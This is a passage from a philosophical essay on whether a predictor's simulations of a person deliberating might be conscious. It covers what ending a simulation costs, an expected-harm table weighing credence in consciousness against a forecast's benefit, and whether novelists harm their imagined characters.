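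A low-fidelity simulation of someone with backache might have a duller ache, a few disconnected moments of aching, or no experience at all. Bostrom's fractions don't apply here, because these are differences in what the experience is like.

### Ending a simulation after its choice

Neal expects that the predictor will switch the simulation off soon after it chooses. How bad this is depends on what makes death bad.

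If only feelings matter, switching off a simulation without warning harms it only by depriving it of any pleasure it might have had later. If desires matter, the predictor has created somebody with plans and then made it impossible to carry them out. If memory and character are what matter in survival, the simulation loses only its ten minutes in the room, because the real person carries on its life.

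A commenter on *[SEQ RERUN] Nonperson Predicates* asked how long someone has to live before their joy makes up for the sadness of their death. If every death is about equally bad, very short lives are the worst ones to create, because they leave the least time for joy to make up for the death.

Arbital suggests storing simulated people instead of discarding them, and making sure that they are happy or at least not suffering. The predictor can't make the simulation's ten minutes in the room more pleasant than the real person's will be, because this might change its choice and spoil her forecast. But once it has chosen, she could let it enjoy an afternoon by a simulated sea, or save it to run again later.

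### A thousand deliberations

Suppose a predictor runs 1,000 simulations of you and each deliberates for ten minutes. If the simulations are conscious and each counts separately, they contain 10,000 minutes of experience, or about 167 hours. The expected amount is this total multiplied by your credence that such simulations are conscious.

Whether she should run them also depends on what the experiences are like and how much good the forecast would do. In this example, an hour of mild worry counts as one unit of harm, and the forecast would do 10 units of good by sparing real people ten such hours. The table compares simulations that are mildly worried throughout with simulations in pain 1,000 times as bad.

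| Credence that the simulations are conscious | Expected experience | Expected harm from mild worry | Expected harm from severe pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83 hours | 83 units | 83,333 units |
| 1% | 1 hour 40 minutes | 1.7 units | 1,667 units |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 minutes | 0.17 units | 167 units |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.6 seconds | 0.0002 units | 0.17 units |

If the simulations are mildly worried, the forecast does more good than harm as long as the credence that they have experiences is below 6 per cent. If they are in severe pain, that credence must be below about 1 in 17,000. If they enjoy puzzling over the boxes, their experiences are a further reason to run them, whatever the credence.

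The table covers only what happens while the simulations are running. If switching one off is like killing a person, a credence of 1 per cent means ten expected deaths, and a credence of 1 in 1,000 means one. Saving ten people some mild worry couldn't justify even one expected death. So for simulations that aren't in pain, your view about switching them off can matter far more than anything in the table.

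The risk is also more uneven than the averages suggest. The 1,000 simulations are all much the same kind of process, so most likely either all of them are conscious or none are. A credence of 1 per cent therefore means that the predictor is taking a 1 per cent chance of causing the whole 167 hours, not that about ten of the simulations will be conscious. Somebody who is especially anxious to avoid moral disasters may refuse to run them even where the expected harm is smaller than the benefit.

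The calculation assumes that hours of experience should be counted as they seem to the simulation. But the predictor runs the simulations faster than real life. At a hundred times normal speed, all 1,000 would take 100 minutes of computer time if she ran them one after another. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* lists as an open question whether the value of an experience depends on its length by the clock or on how long it seems to last. Ten minutes of pain would presumably seem just as long to the simulation at either speed, which is a strong reason to count all 167 hours.

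A predictor could also simulate many people. If she ran 1,000 simulations of each of a million people, the simulations would contain about 19,000 years of deliberation. At a credence of 1 per cent, that is 190 expected years.

### Novelists and their characters

If every imagined person mattered, a lot of ordinary thinking would be morally wrong. Deciding how to break bad news to a friend would mean upsetting several imagined versions of them. Novelists would do even more harm, since people advise them to be cruel to their characters. One of Yudkowsky's readers pointed out this advice and wondered whether an author's idea of a character might already be detailed enough to be a person.

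This objection is a serious problem for anybody who thinks being a ghost in eva's sense is enough for moral status, because eva counts story characters as ghosts. The usual reply is that the people we imagine aren't detailed enough to matter, because hardly any of the thinking and feeling attributed to them actually takes place, as with the novelist's detective.

How detailed a model is, in the sense that matters morally, depends on how much thinking and feeling goes on in it, and not only on its accuracy. A fictional character has no original to resemble, and a poor likeness of you could still be somebody. A simulation of your thinking that gets your sense of humour wrong may involve nearly as much thought and feeling as goes on in you, while a good caricature may involve very little.

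Nobody knows how complex a predicted mind must be to be sentient. Yudkowsky asks whether a human mind is the simplest kind that can be, which would be a remarkable coincidence. Some predictions are still riskier than others. Suppose there is a one in a billion chance that readers' imaginings of a suffering character are conscious. If a hundred million people each spend ten hours reading the novel, the result is one expected hour of suffering, against a billion hours of reading that people mostly enjoy. A functionalist might think a thought simulation has a 50 per cent or greater chance of being conscious, in which case a single ten-minute run would contain at least five expected minutes of experience.

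Another way to excuse authors is to say that people may do whatever they like to their own creations. The reader who raised the problem considered this defense and found it distasteful. It would also excuse the predictor, however much her simulations suffered. Parents create their children too, and almost nobody thinks this gives them the right to be cruel.
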